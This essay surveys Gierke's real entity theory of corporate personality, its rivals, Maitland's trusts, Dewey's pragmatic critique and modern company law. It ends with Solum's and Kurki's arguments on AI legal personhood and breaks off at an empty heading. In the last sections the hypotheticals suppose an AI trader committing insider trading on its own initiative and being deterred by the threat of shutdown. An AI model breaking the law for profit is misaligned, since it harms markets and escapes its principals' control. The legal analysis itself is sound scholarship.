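# Gierke's real entity theory of corporate personality and the legal personhood of AI

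## What did Gierke mean by calling a group a real person?

A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as a holder of rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, but so are many other things, such as companies. If a company owns a warehouse, the land register lists the company's name, not the shareholders'. A trader whose goods spoil under the warehouse's leaking roof sues the company and collects damages from the company's funds. Even if every shareholder sells out to strangers during the case, the company still owns the warehouse and remains the defendant. The company lawyer Fleischer (2023), in *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht*, quotes a German statute of 1889 that describes this status without using the term "legal person". Under the statute, a registered cooperative has rights and duties of its own, can acquire land, and can sue and be sued. In the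 older legal literature, "corporation" means any group or body with this status, including universities, towns and churches as well as business corporations.

Such a statute doesn't explain what the name on the register refers to. Otto von Gierke (1841–1921), a legal historian who taught in Breslau, Heidelberg and Berlin, thought it refers to something real, an organised group that exists and acts as a unit before the law recognises it as a person. This is the real entity theory. The literature on it grew so large that Martin Wolff, a German jurist in exile, told an Oxford audience in 1938 that continental legal authors fell into two groups, those who had written on the nature of legal persons and those who had not yet done so. By then, German interest had faded. Fleischer finds it reviving in this century, in disputes over whether corporations have fundamental rights and can commit crimes.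 Lawyers also turn to the corporation as the precedent when they ask whether an AI system could be a legal person.

### Fiction, concession, aggregate

According to the fiction theory, only human beings are real persons, and a corporation is a person merely by legal pretence. In the introduction to his 1900 translation of Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age*, the English legal historian F. W. Maitland reports Gierke's finding that the phrase *persona ficta*, "fictitious person", began with Sinibald Fieschi, who became Pope Innocent IV in 1243. The corporations that church lawyers had in mind were cathedral and collegiate churches. Innocent concluded that a person that exists only by fiction can neither sin nor commit a civil wrong (a delict, or in English law a tort). He could forbid the excommunication of corporate bodies as pope, but he failed to persuade his fellow lawyers that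 corporations were immune from charges of crime or tort.

Friedrich Carl von Savigny (1779–1861), a leading German authority on Roman law, gave the theory its modern form in 1840. He held that law exists for the sake of each human being's moral freedom, so "person" and "human being" originally coincide. The law then extends legal capacity by fiction to artificial subjects, but only for the purposes of property. As Maitland explains, Savigny's corporation can own things but cannot know, intend or do anything. Its officers act for it as a guardian acts for a small child or a lunatic. They cannot be its agents, because appointing an agent is itself an act, and a corporation that could perform that act could perform others. Fleischer shows that Savigny was asking which property rights the law gives groups. He did not address whether groups are real, though his critics often accused him of denying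 that they exist.

The concession theory holds that a corporation's powers exist only because the state has granted them. Savigny accepted this as well as the fiction theory, and he linked the two. He argued that a human being's physical presence is enough to establish legal capacity, but an imagined subject has no physical presence, so only the state can give it that capacity. If private people could create legal persons at will, nobody could be sure who held which rights, and there would be room for fraud. But one can accept either theory without the other. Someone who thinks corporate personality is a fiction may be happy to let any group of citizens create a corporation by filing a form, and someone who thinks groups are real may still want the state to license them, as it licenses doctors. The English judge Edward Coke made the two claims separately in 1612, writing that a corporation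 rests "only in intendment and consideration of the law" and also that nobody can create one without the King. In nineteenth-century Germany, free incorporation had supporters among both adherents and opponents of the fiction theory.

Gierke conceded that a group is a person only by virtue of a legal rule, and that the law may grant or refuse this status, though doing so arbitrarily betrays the idea of law. But he denied that the law creates the group by granting it this status.

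On the aggregate theory, a corporation is only its members and the legal relations among them. The German writer usually associated with this theory is Rudolf von Jhering (1818–1892), like Savigny a scholar of Roman law, and Maitland also associates him with it. Maitland called it the "Bracket Theory" because it treats the corporate name like a bracket in algebra, which can be removed to leave only individuals. He complained that English writers sometimes spoke of this theory when they had the fiction theory in mind. The two theories differ on who owns the warehouse. For Savigny, it belongs to an imagined owner distinct from the shareholders, even taken together, whereas for Jhering the shareholders own it and the company's name is shorthand for them.

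In 1902, on becoming rector of the University of Berlin, Gierke argued in *Das Wesen der menschlichen Verbände* ("The Nature of Human Associations") against treating a group as either a fiction or an aggregate of its members. He first presented the aggregate theorists' dismissal of the fictional person as a bloodless ghost and a scarecrow dressed up as a man, then rejected their theory too. He tested both theories on the state. If the state is a fiction, citizens owe their property and their lives to an invention, and the king governs as guardian to a lunatic. If it is an aggregate, there is only a ruler and those who obey him, a conclusion that some German constitutional lawyers accepted. Gierke thought that legal history had made both positions untenable, and he suggested that the idea of group personality must correspond to something real because it was so hard to get rid of. The inference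 is weak, since an idea can survive because it is useful. Maitland, though sympathetic, left open whether group personality was a deep truth or "a surprisingly stable product of mankind's propensity to feign".

### From members to a legal person

Gierke built the historical case in *Das deutsche Genossenschaftsrecht* ("The German Law of Fellowship"). The first of its four volumes appeared in 1868, and much of it is available in English as *Community in Historical Perspective* (1990). "Fellowship" is Maitland's translation of *Genossenschaft*, Gierke's word for the groups that people build from below, from the guild and the village community upwards. Gierke's 1902 address gives the theory in its most compact form, from the founding of a group to its legal status.

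Gierke held that people found an association through what he called a creative collective act, not a contract. The parties to a contract remain as separate as before, whereas the founders of an association create a new party. He applied this to any private club and to the German Empire. Each member still keeps a private sphere, which the rules of membership separate from the part of life that belongs to the group. According to Martinek (2012), in *Otto von Gierke (1841–1921)*, the 1868 volume also contains the idea that the unity and its many members exist for each other, each as both end and means.

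The group then forms a will. Suppose a hundred members vote sixty to forty to buy a field. A contract would bind only those who agreed to it, yet the association has decided to buy, and the forty belong to the body that decided. Gierke explained this by saying that the members' votes are partial wills, which the procedure combines into one common will. He noted that the legal rules governing this process are unusual. No statute prescribes the order in which an individual must weigh motives before choosing. But a group's inner deliberations are also dealings between people, so the law can regulate them from the first proposal, through debate and voting, to the execution of the decision. He called these rules social law, and thought the concepts of individual law, above all contract, could not account for them.

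Gierke used the idea of an organ to explain how a group acts on its will. An organ is a person or body, such as a mayor, a board or a general meeting, through which the group itself acts. He argued that when an organ acts within its competence, the group as a whole acts directly, just as a human being sees when the eye sees and grasps when the hand grasps. An agent, by contrast, is one complete person acting on behalf of another.

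Recognition comes last, and many real groups never receive it. Gierke's examples were a people without a state, the community of nations, a religious community apart from its church, social classes, and political parties that lack an organised form. He thought many such groups were very powerful, and counted nationality among the strong forces that shape law, language and custom. But the law can treat a group as a person only if its unity has taken shape in a legal organisation. In his theory, real unity is therefore necessary for personality but not sufficient.

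Gierke also thought that group persons arise in different ways. In *Arten der Verbandspersönlichkeit*, a section of his treatise on German private law, Gierke (1895) distinguished the corporation proper from the institution (*Anstalt*). A corporation's personality comes from itself, and its "soul" is a common will. An institution receives its personality from outside. Its soul is the will of a founder, and its body is an arrangement that keeps bringing new people into the service of that will. He admitted that the line was often somewhat arbitrary. Universities, for example, counted as corporations in Bavaria and Hesse and as institutions in Prussia.

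### How literally he took the organism

Gierke said that groups were living beings, and readers have wondered ever since how literally he meant it. In the 1902 address he harshly criticized the excesses of his own side. Some writers had looked for human limbs in the state and made the foreign minister its nose. Others had called the state male and the church female, and discussed their quarrelsome marriage. He also rejected the scientific version, in which sociologists studied the anatomy and physiology of society and modeled groups of people with free will on colonies of cells. He said that a comparison can clarify a thing but cannot explain it, and that it is a mistake to infer from a few shared features that the others must match.

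Gierke used "organism" to mean an ordered whole that takes in and sheds parts, maintains itself through their purposeful cooperation, and has a unity that is more than their sum and stays constant while they change. Groups and animals both fit this description, and he classed them together as living things. But the bonds inside a group are mental, made and unmade by people acting for reasons, and he thought this put them beyond the reach of natural science. He therefore meant literally that groups are alive, but meant comparisons to bodily anatomy figuratively. He answered the complaint that he was explaining one mystery by another by saying that nobody knows what life is either, yet biologists still use the concept.

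### The chairman's ditch

Suppose the chairman of a growers' association manages its land. To save its seed store from a flood, he has the association's ditch emptied over a neighbour's field, and the neighbour loses the crop. Who owes the neighbour compensation?

On Savigny's version of the fiction theory, only the chairman is liable. The association cannot intend or act, so it cannot do wrong, and like a ward, it does not answer for the misdeeds of its guardian. The neighbour can claim from the association only what it gained by the deed, since Savigny allowed actions for unjust enrichment.

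On the aggregate theory, the association itself plays no part in the analysis. The chairman is liable for what he did. The members are also liable if they ordered it, or if the law makes principals liable for what their agents do in the course of business. The theory doesn't settle whether the members must pay from their own pockets or only from the common fund.

Under the concession theory, the answer depends on the charter or the statute. The association is liable only if the state has made such bodies liable for their officers' wrongs, because nothing in the nature of the group makes it so. Without such a rule, a strict lawyer may add that no government grants a power to flood the neighbours, so the chairman acted outside the association's powers.

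In Gierke's view, the association itself flooded the field, so it is at fault and owes damages for its own wrong. The chairman was its organ, and the decision he made in the course of his office was the association's decision. He is also a person in his own right, and the theory does not excuse him. If he had knocked the neighbour down in a quarrel at a wedding, he would have acted as a private man and the association would owe nothing. But Gierke said that the group acts when an organ functions *properly* within its competence, and flooding a field is hardly proper. The doctrine works only if competence means the area of business entrusted to the officer, in this case managing the land, rather than permission for the particular act.

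The difference between an organ and an agent affects liability. If the chairman is an agent, his malice is his own, and the neighbour needs a separate rule to hold anyone else liable for it. No such rule is needed if he is an organ, because his malice is then the group's own. The German Civil Code, in force since 1900, has a rule of each kind. Section 31 makes an association liable for damage that its board or another constitutionally appointed representative does to outsiders in carrying out their duties. Under section 831, which covers hired help, an employer can escape liability by proving that it took care in choosing and supervising the worker.

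### The quarrel over the Civil Code

Those sections came out of a long dispute. University-trained lawyers had brought Roman law into Germany on a large scale in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and by the nineteenth the country's legal historians had split into Romanists and Germanists. The Romanists, led by Savigny, wanted to restore Roman law to its classical purity. The Germanists collected the remains of native law and wanted modern law to build on them. Gierke's teacher in Berlin, Georg Beseler, was among the leading Germanists. He had argued since the 1840s that German fellowships did not fit the Roman scheme and did not depend on the state's will to come into existence. The dispute was also political, because governments distrusted private associations, while Beseler and Gierke wanted people to be able to form them freely.

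When the first draft of the Code appeared in 1888, Gierke attacked it as individualist and Romanist, and a year later he published a counter-draft. In an 1889 lecture, translated as *The Social Role of Private Law*, he called for "a drop of socialist ointment" in private law. The government never appointed him to a drafting commission; according to Martinek, officials feared that he would use the seat to advertise himself. His criticism still influenced the second draft, for instance on the employer's duty of care and longer notice periods for skilled staff.

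The drafters of the German Civil Code declined to choose between theories of the legal person. They wrote that constructing and justifying the concept was a task for scholars. They described legal personality as a capacity for property that a rule of positive law attaches to an association or a fund, which resembles Savigny's view, and section 26 gives the board the position of a statutory representative, like a guardian. Yet they also made associations liable for wrongs, as Gierke had argued they should be. Fleischer thinks that settling these practical questions did much to end the debate in Germany.

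### What a group will is

The theory depends on the group's will, and it is hard to say what that will is beyond the wills of the members. The American philosopher John Dewey later objected to the word "will" itself. In *Begriff und Wesen des objektiven Rechts*, another section of the private law treatise, Gierke (1895) wrote that the life of a community takes place in individuals, who can follow the common current, resist it or redirect it. He did not believe that the group had a separate mind. This raises the question of why we should count anything besides the individuals.

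Gierke first replied that the unity of a human being is no more visible than that of a group. We infer a state from seeing a regiment march past and voters drop papers into a box, just as we infer a person from seeing a body move. This answers the objection that groups are unreal because nobody can see them, but it gives no positive reason to believe in them. Gierke knew this, since he said that only indirect proof was possible.

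Gierke's indirect proof starts from what groups produce. Law, custom, language and economic life are not sums of individual contributions in the way a pile of stones is, because no isolated person could make even a small piece of any of them. So the group that produces them must be more than the sum of its members. He also argued from inner experience that if we subtract from ourselves our nation, church, profession and family, we no longer recognise what is left. He recalled standing on Unter den Linden in Berlin on 15 July 1870, days before the war with France, and feeling his separate existence almost vanish.

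This is good evidence that groups shape people and achieve things that individuals cannot, but much weaker evidence that groups have a will. A language community creates a language without deciding anything, and Gierke himself did not count a patriotic crowd as a legal person. The case for a will rests on organised groups, which have procedures for reaching decisions, but a critic can reply that those procedures come from the law. Gierke answered that the law organises a unity it did not create. He pointed to constitutional crises in which the organs of a state deadlock and one side prevails by breaking the existing law. The state carries on, he argued, so its unity cannot have come from the rules that failed. This argument is convincing for states and old churches, but less so for a small company that exists because somebody recently registered it.

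Gierke also had a moral reason to want the theory to be true. At the end of the address, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Otto Gierke on the Relationship between the Individual and the Community (1902)*, he argued that nobody can have a moral duty to die for a mere sum of other individuals, so the whole must be worth more than its parts.

Gierke accepted an awkward consequence of his view. If a corporation's will is a common will, a corporation with only one member cannot have a will. He concluded that a business corporation ceases to be a legal person when all its shares pass to one owner, and that a court may then dissolve it. Savigny had taught, from Roman texts, that a corporation, once founded, can continue with a single member. In 1888 the German supreme court relied on a Roman text to side with Savigny in a case about a mining company, and later courts kept to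 the result. One-member companies continued to own property and defend lawsuits, though they had no group for the law to recognise.

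## Does the law need to know whether a group is real?

English law offered the reverse case, in which groups owned land and governed themselves for centuries without being legal persons. Maitland's *Trust and Corporation* (1904) described these groups for readers of a Viennese law journal, because German law had no equivalent of the trust, which made them possible.

Under a trust, one person legally owns property but must use it for the benefit of others. A club that wants a house puts it in the names of a few trustees. If a neighbour disputes the boundary, the trustees go to court as owners, and the judge has no reason to ask what the club is. The Jockey Club acquired Newmarket Heath in this way and could then decide who was allowed on the racecourse. The London Library also held its large house and more than 200,000 books through trustees. The Inns of Court, the societies to which English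 barristers belong, were not corporations either.

Under Henry VIII, an Act of 1532 targeted trusts of land for guilds and brotherhoods that had no charter, because these trusts deprived the king of the dues he collected when a landholder died. Elizabethan lawyers decided that the Act applied only to trusts for superstitious purposes. Maitland, in *The Unincorporated Body*, pointed out that these lawyers belonged to the Inns of Court, which relied on such trusts themselves. He concluded that the English had in effect made corporations without asking king or Parliament. This is awkward for the concession theory, though its defenders can reply that the trusts had value only because a royal court, the Chancery, enforced them.

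Lawyers explained the clubs much as the aggregate theory would, saying that the members owned the property together and had contracted to follow the rules. Maitland thought this a poor fit because in practice a member could not sell his share and his creditors could not seize it. His share shrank whenever the club elected someone new, and he lost it if he stopped paying his subscription. To account for this, lawyers had to suppose that every election produced a new contract between the newcomer and all the existing members, though nobody knew they were making one. The merchant who supplied the club's wine thought of the club as a single customer. From 1862 any seven people could turn their society into a corporation by registering it, but many wealthy clubs and learned societies kept their trustees. Maitland attributed this to a vague belief that they would lose some of their independence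 by registering.

### How far Maitland went

The clubs supported Gierke's case, because people treated them as units although the law did not. Maitland remarked that a man thinks of his club as a living and honourable being, and of a joint-stock company as a machine that pays dividends. But the clubs managed comfortably without the legal status Gierke wanted for such groups.

It is hard to tell how far Maitland accepted the theory. In his 1900 introduction to Gierke, he wrote that its supporters wanted it to be philosophically true, morally righteous, practically convenient and genuinely German, among other things. He does not sound like a convert. He added that the theory might seem to carry its head among the clouds, though perhaps no higher than the fiction theory.

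Maitland went further in a Cambridge lecture, "Moral Personality and Legal Personality", which H. A. L. Fisher included in *The Collected Papers* (1911). He called the corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". A corporation cannot marry, but many legal statements about *x* and *y* stay true whether the letters stand for two men, two corporations, or one of each. He then argued that people treat organised groups the same way in ordinary moral judgements. Suppose a state called Nusquamia owes you money and is talking of repudiating the debt. You are indignant, but it is hard to say with whom, and you do not think each Nusquamian owes you a small share. Maitland doubted that anyone could easily restate the debt as duties on particular living people, and he challenged moral philosophers to try. He also warned that a legislator who tolerates a group while denying its unity will deal "wild blows"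 at members and outsiders alike.

The Nusquamia argument shows at most that we cannot do without statements about what groups owe, and it does not require groups to have a will. Maitland seems to have seen this, since he said that the philosophy was no affair of his and called group personality a "triumphant fiction, if fiction it be". Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, seems right to have judged that Maitland leaned towards the real entity theory but was much more interested in comparing German and English law. Dewey also noticed that Maitland's account of trusts contains plenty of material for denying the theory.

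### The railwaymen and the Free Church

Two decisions of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, turned the question into a public dispute. In the Taff Vale case of 1901, a Welsh railway company sued a railway workers' union over a strike. The union was not a corporation, and trustees held its property. Maitland thought that a few years earlier most English lawyers would have said that only the individual wrongdoers, or the people who employed them, could be liable. The Lords ruled that the union must pay for the damage out of the funds its trustees held.

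On Gierke's principles this decision was progress, because the union had acted and so the union paid. The unions were appalled. Kirby (2017) explains in *History, Law and Freedom* that English unions, unlike their German counterparts, had avoided legal personality because it would make them liable for employers' losses in strikes. Maitland had argued for the legal personality of associations in a paper he read a few months before the decision, but he did not expect jurisprudence to settle the matter and predicted that social policy would come first. In 1906 Parliament gave trade unions immunity from such claims.

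A trust protects a group from outsiders, but it can also bind the group to the purposes of people long dead, as the Free Church case of 1904 showed. Most of the Free Church of Scotland had merged with another Presbyterian church in 1900, but a small minority had refused. Trustees held the church's property for a body with the founders' principles, one of which was that the state should support an established church. The House of Lords found that the majority had abandoned those principles and awarded the property to the minority. Maitland wrote that "the dead hand fell with a resounding slap upon the living body". Parliament intervened in 1905 to divide the property.

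English supporters of the real entity theory emphasized these cases, especially the second. They said the church's majority would have kept the property if the judges had seen the church as a living body that could change its mind. Dewey found this logic strange. A bad result from a court that treats groups as fictions does not show that groups are real persons, because the court might have reached a better result in another way. For instance, the Lords could have read the trust as allowing the church to revise its doctrine. They would have needed a view about what the founders intended and what later members could fairly expect, but not a theory of group wills.

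### Dewey's two kinds of definition

Dewey proposed to use Maitland's phrase as the whole legal meaning of "person". Calling something a person would then mean only that it has whatever rights and duties the courts find it to have. The word's meaning in psychology or morals would be irrelevant, just as nobody argues that a dry wine must have the properties of a dry solid. Dewey also gave the example of married women, who could not make contracts under the old common law. If several of them had formed a corporation, a court might have said that they had no power to form it. But once the court accepted that the corporation existed, nobody would have argued that it could not make contracts because its members could not.

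Dewey opposed the assumption that a thing must have certain inner properties before it can be a legal person. He thought that Maitland had slipped into this assumption. Maitland's term "right-and-duty-bearing unit" sounds neutral, but his discussion relied on Gierke's picture of a group with a will of its own. The French jurist Léon Michoud did something similar when he declared "person" a purely legal notion, then asked whether a being's nature allowed one to attribute rights to it. According to Dewey, this search for an essence common to human beings and corporations produced both sides of the old debate. Writers who found no such essence called the corporation a fiction, so anyone who rejected that view had to find one.

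An obvious objection is that if a thing's nature does not matter, nothing stops trees or molecules from being legal persons. Dewey first replied that courts do their work without agreeing on what a legal subject is, so the law could remain agnostic. But he expected lawyers to answer that the courts' practice must imply some theory, and that stating it is better than leaving it hidden. He therefore distinguished definitions that state a thing's inner nature, which he traced to Greek logic, from those that state its effects on other things. He took the second kind from Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, but pointed out that one need not be a pragmatist to use it. Writers on mathematics and physics had reached a similar method, because a science can study how objects relate without knowing what they are like inside.

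On the second kind of definition, a legal subject is anything whose social consequences vary with the rights and duties it bears. If a court makes the growers' association pay for flooding its neighbour, the association may tell its chairman to leave the ditch alone next time. A tree will behave the same way whatever duties a statute gives it. Dewey thought that which bodies have such consequences is a question of fact, but whether we call all of them "persons", or only some, is a matter of words.

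Dewey treated "will" in the same way. We decide whether someone acted intentionally by looking at what they did and what followed, much as we decide whether they were negligent, and nobody supposes that negligence is a force inside the person. He compared believers in the will to schoolteachers who talk of "inattention" as if it were a thing in the pupil. If Dewey is right, Gierke's critics and defenders were arguing about a will that the law never needed to find.

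### Opposite ends

Dewey argues from history that lawyers and politicians have used every theory of personality for opposite purposes. His best example is trade unions. Some people called the union a real person to make it pay for the damage it caused, and others to raise its dignity and protect it from outside control. Among those who denied that it was a person, some wanted to shield other workers from it or make collective bargaining harder. Others wanted to keep its funds out of reach of lawsuits, since the individual members had no property worth seizing.

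The English political theorist Ernest Barker wanted the law to treat the state as a person so that it would answer for its officials' wrongs. The French jurist Léon Duguit denied that the state had any personality, but he also wanted officials to answer for their wrongs. In the United States, judges described the business corporation as artificial and fictitious, then gave it the constitutional protections of a natural person.

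This shows how easily a lawyer can change the conclusion by adding a premise, for instance that a real person deserves freedom from control, or that a real person must pay its debts. Those premises need a defence of their own, and once they have one, the theory of personality adds little to the argument. This does not prove any of the theories false, since people can misuse a true theory. The choice between them can also matter, as it did in the case of the flooded field, where they led to different conclusions about the association's liability.

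Dewey ended with a sentence by the English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, which Maitland had also admired. Dicey wrote that when people bind themselves together for a common purpose, they create a body that differs from its members by nature and not by legal fiction. Dewey agreed, and asked why anyone thought this had any bearing on personality. He answered that individualists had used the word "fictitious" to deny that a corporation had any social reality behind it. Their opponents wanted to assert the plain fact that it did, and felt obliged to say that the corporation was a real person.

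### What Dewey's test brings back

Under Dewey's criterion, the law still has to find out whether something can heed a duty, an ability that no statute could give a tree, for example. An association can do so because it has meetings that take decisions, officers who carry them out and funds to pay with. These facts may hold before the association has any legal status. The Jockey Club could have changed its rules in response to a court order without ever becoming a corporation. So Dewey brings back something close to the organisation that Gierke required, but leaves out Gierke's further claim that a common will explains what the group does.

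The two tests differ on timing. A company registered this morning may have had no organisation yesterday, so on Gierke's view there was nothing for the law to recognise. For Dewey, it is enough that the company will behave differently once it has directors who worry about being sued.

Dewey's criterion is also ambiguous. He wrote that legal subjects "act differently, or have different consequences", depending on their rights and duties, but these are separate tests. A newborn who inherits a house does not act differently because she owns it. Her ownership has consequences because adults act differently towards her. If that is enough, a tree can qualify too, since people may leave it standing if it has a right not to be felled and a guardian who can sue. If it is not enough, newborns fail the test, although Dewey counted infants among the bearers of rights and duties. Requiring the subject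 to act differently makes sense for duties, which are pointless unless their bearer can respond to them. For rights, it makes sense to require only different consequences. Dewey did not separate the two tests, so anyone who applies his criterion to AI systems has to choose between them.

### The organisation and the company

Company lawyers still argue about the real entity theory. In *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics*, Micheler and Chim (2025) defend a modern version against two critics, Stephen Bainbridge and Susan Watson. Bainbridge regards a corporation as a web of contracts among individuals and thinks only people can act. He calls the theory empty metaphysics. He cites the American legal philosopher Felix Cohen, who mocked a New York court for deciding whether it could hear a case by asking where the corporation was. Cohen wrote that nobody has ever seen a corporation. He thought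 the court should have asked how hard it would be for injured plaintiffs to sue in another state and for the company to defend itself in many. The objection is close to Dewey's.

Watson grants that a working company acquires a social identity, with a reputation and an outlook of its own. But she holds that its legal personality comes from incorporation alone. The registrar does not check whether a group already exists. A shelf company, which has never done any business, is as much a legal person as a large manufacturer. For Watson, the core of a company is a separate fund of assets rather than an association of people.

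Micheler and Chim accept that only human beings act and that incorporation creates the company, but they distinguish the company from the organisation. The organisation is a social fact. People treat it as a unit, and its routines, rules and habits outlast the people who follow them. The company is a legal vehicle that an organisation can use to own property, make contracts and appear in court. English law already deals with some organisations that have no such vehicle, since partnerships and unincorporated associations can arise without registration.

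Micheler and Chim take their evidence for the organisation from social science. In a study of 53 semiconductor firms, Warren Boeker found that those founded early in the industry's history tended to keep trying to be first to market, while later entrants tended to look for a niche. Diane Vaughan traced the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a culture at NASA that had come to accept warning signs as normal, and found no single person to blame. This evidence is better than Gierke's because it shows that an organisation's structure can outlast its staff and lead people to do things they would not otherwise do. But like Gierke's example of language, it does not show that the group itself acts. Micheler and Chim are also not quite consistent, because they insist that all actors are human beings but later describe organisations as autonomous actors.

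They then argue that company law makes most sense as a set of tools for organisations. Every English company must have at least one shareholder and one director, and the law treats these as distinct roles even when one person fills both. Statutes also set procedures for shareholders' meetings and duties for directors. None of this would be needed just to hold a fund, since a trustee could do that. A company can also start with one pound of capital, or with none if its members only guarantee its debts. Watson could answer that limited liability, which keeps the company's assets apart from the shareholders', suits a fund just as well.

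To explain shelf companies, Micheler and Chim compare the company to a chair. People stand on chairs and let cats sleep on them, but chairs are still shaped to fit a seated person. The comparison explains why company law looks as it does. It also supports Watson's main point, because a company can be a full legal person with no organisation behind it.

This version keeps much of Gierke's theory, since the group is still more than the sum of its members, persists while they change and can exist before the law recognizes it. It drops the common will, the living organism and the claim that a legal person must have a real group behind it. That removes Gierke's difficulty with the one-member company, which becomes a vehicle with a single user. Micheler and Chim also reject the comparison of directors to a brain controlling a body, since employees can resist or reinterpret their orders. Their criticism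 of the metaphor is fair, but it applies less to Gierke, who allowed for such resistance.

The modern version also claims less about what the law should do. Micheler and Chim say it does not settle how much power shareholders should have, or whether companies should pursue profit. Dewey could have accepted most of this. He did not object to the word "person" once lawyers had stated the facts about a group independently of that word.

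## What do Solum and Kurki take from corporations when they ask about AI?

Arguments about legal personhood for AI usually begin with the corporation. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), which later writers treat as the classic article on the subject, Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights. He did not mention Gierke, Maitland or Dewey. He took the usual definition of a legal person from the American jurist John Chipman Gray. Gray reduced corporations to relations among their owners and managers, and thought that calling anything a person was a fiction unless it had intelligence and will. People disagree about whether an AI could have either, so Solum looked instead at what particular legal roles require.

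### The AI trustee

Maitland's clubs relied on human trustees. Solum imagined software taking over a trustee's work in three stages. At first, a program invests the funds, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee checks its work and makes the final decisions. Later, programs invest better than people do, and settlors (the people who set up trusts) begin to require the trustee to follow the program's advice. One human can then sign the papers for thousands of trusts and gets involved only when somebody sues. Finally, a settlor names the program itself as trustee instead of a human, to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes steal.

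American law already allowed governments and corporations to be trustees. Solum did not think this settled whether an AI could be one, because a corporation has human directors and officers. But he added in a footnote that an AI has owners and programmers, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. He also did not think it mattered that somebody would own the AI, since shareholders own corporations and corporations can still be trustees.

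Solum then considered whether an AI could answer for its mistakes. A trustee who invests carelessly must make good the loss, and one who steals may go to prison. An AI has no money of its own, and nobody can jail it. Solum replied that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. Insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongs, however, so he also considered the purposes of punishment. If the aim is deterrence, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring. If the aim is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach the public a lesson, punishing a program seems to make no sense. He admitted that this was a deep problem, but said it was not unique to AI, because the law also punishes corporations, and it is far from certain that a corporation can deserve punishment. A penalty on an AI might fall on its owners, as a fine on a corporation does.

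Gierke would have rejected the comparison because, in his view, the growers' association that flooded the field was itself at fault, so a penalty would fall on the wrongdoer. Solum also made his argument easier by assuming a program that cannot steal. He conceded in a footnote that a more intelligent program might break the law on its own initiative, for instance by trading on inside information gathered from other AIs.

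The other objection was that an AI would lack judgment. If a settlor had told the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, a program might have kept buying them after the revolution because the price was low. A trustee may also have to be fair between one beneficiary who needs income now and another who will inherit the capital, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. Solum suggested that settlors could write simple terms, or provide for a human to take over in a crisis. But he found no sign that the law recognised trustees for easy trusts only, so under the existing rules an AI would have to be good enough for trusts in general. He thought that machines able to cope with complex novelty were "not on the immediate horizon". That remark was about the expert systems of 1992 and is now only of historical interest, but the standard he set for a trustee does not depend on it.

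### The human in reserve

If the terms of the trust name a human to take over in a crisis, a critic can say that she was the real trustee all along, because she has the power to make the difficult decisions. Solum considered two versions of this claim. One is that making such decisions is the essence of being a trustee. He answered that trusteeship has no essence beyond the purposes for which people use it. He quoted Felix Cohen, who had criticized a court for trying to locate a corporation and also mocked a "heaven of legal concepts" where ideas exist untouched by human life.

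Solum answered the other, practical version by pointing out that an AI might run thousands of trusts for years without ever calling for help. It would be odd to say that their real trustee was some unidentified person who had never had anything to do with them. He compared the AI to a friend who looks after a trust for the settlor's children, on the understanding that somebody else will step in if there is a lawsuit. If no lawsuit comes, nobody doubts that the friend was the real trustee.

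This seems right about who did the work. The critic might still want a human in the post so that there is somebody to sue, but that is a policy argument, which can be made without the word "real". Solum concluded that the legal test should be whether an AI can do the job, regardless of its inner mental life. This is close to Dewey's view that the law should define its subjects by their effects.

### When a corporation is a placeholder

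In the second thought experiment, an AI sues its owner for its freedom under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States. The AI's lawyer might point out that corporations have constitutional rights, such as freedom of speech and the right to compensation when the government takes their property.

Solum thought this did not help the AI, because a corporation may be no more than a "placeholder" for the rights of humans. If the state seizes a company's warehouse, the shareholders are poorer. The AI in the lawsuit does not stand in for anyone, and the human closest to it is the defendant.

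The placeholder argument briefly states the aggregate theory, and Solum noted that it was controversial. The philosopher Roger Scruton had argued that corporations have moral responsibilities that are not reducible to those of individuals, and the legal philosopher John Finnis had replied that they do not. But Solum's conclusion can hold even if Scruton is right, because a group of people could have rights as a group without a machine having any.

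Some constitutional rights for AIs might be justifiable even if AIs are not conscious. Free speech for AIs, for instance, could give human listeners useful information. But Solum was asking about rights that protect an AI for its own sake. He thought consciousness mattered for these rights because they presume that their holder has ends of its own. He did not think anyone knew enough to rule out a conscious machine. He thought the best evidence of consciousness would be the AI's behaviour together with a well-tested theory of how human minds work.

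### The Bundle Theory

In "The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences", a chapter of his book *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, the Finnish legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019) offers a way to sort proposals for making AIs legal persons, without arguing for or against them. He rejects the usual definition of a legal person as anything that holds rights or duties. If a parliament came to believe that household robots feel pain and forbade cruelty to them, the robots would have a legal right, provided they matter morally. Kurki doubts that this would make them legal persons, since animals have similar protection and lawyers still class animals as property.

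Kurki's alternative is the Bundle Theory, which his *Legal Personhood* (2023) sets out more briefly. It treats legal personhood as a cluster of separable legal positions, called incidents, much as ownership is a cluster of rights over a thing. A being can have some incidents and lack others, and there is no exact point at which it has enough to be a legal person. The passive incidents, which require no ability to act, include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, and the rule that nobody else can own the holder. A newborn has all of these, and a guardian can sue in her name. The active incidents are the power to manage one's own affairs, for example by making contracts, and responsibility for crimes and other wrongs. Adults normally have both sets. The distinction between passive and active incidents separates the two tests that Dewey's criterion treated as one.

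Kurki argues that an AI could be a purely passive legal person, like a newborn, only if it had ultimate value, meaning it mattered for its own sake. Any other AI would have to qualify through what it can do. He thinks it makes sense to contract with an AI if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour after signing, even if it does not understand anything in the way a human does.

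Kurki treats punishment in the same way, and takes up the kind of case that Solum had set aside. An AI that trades shares might work out that insider trading is profitable, even allowing for the risk of a fine. A larger fine or a threat to disable the system would change the result. The threat would work even if the AI felt no fear, as long as it recognised that it could not reach its goals once it was switched off. Kurki doubts that designers could avoid the problem by building AIs that always obey the law, because some designers would refuse and an AI could be mistaken about what the law requires. It can even be useful for an AI to break a contract. He imagines a small hotel that moves a family of four to a cheaper room across the road so that a party of twelve can have the whole building. This leaves everyone better off, but the hotel has broken its contract with the family.

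### Who controls the platform

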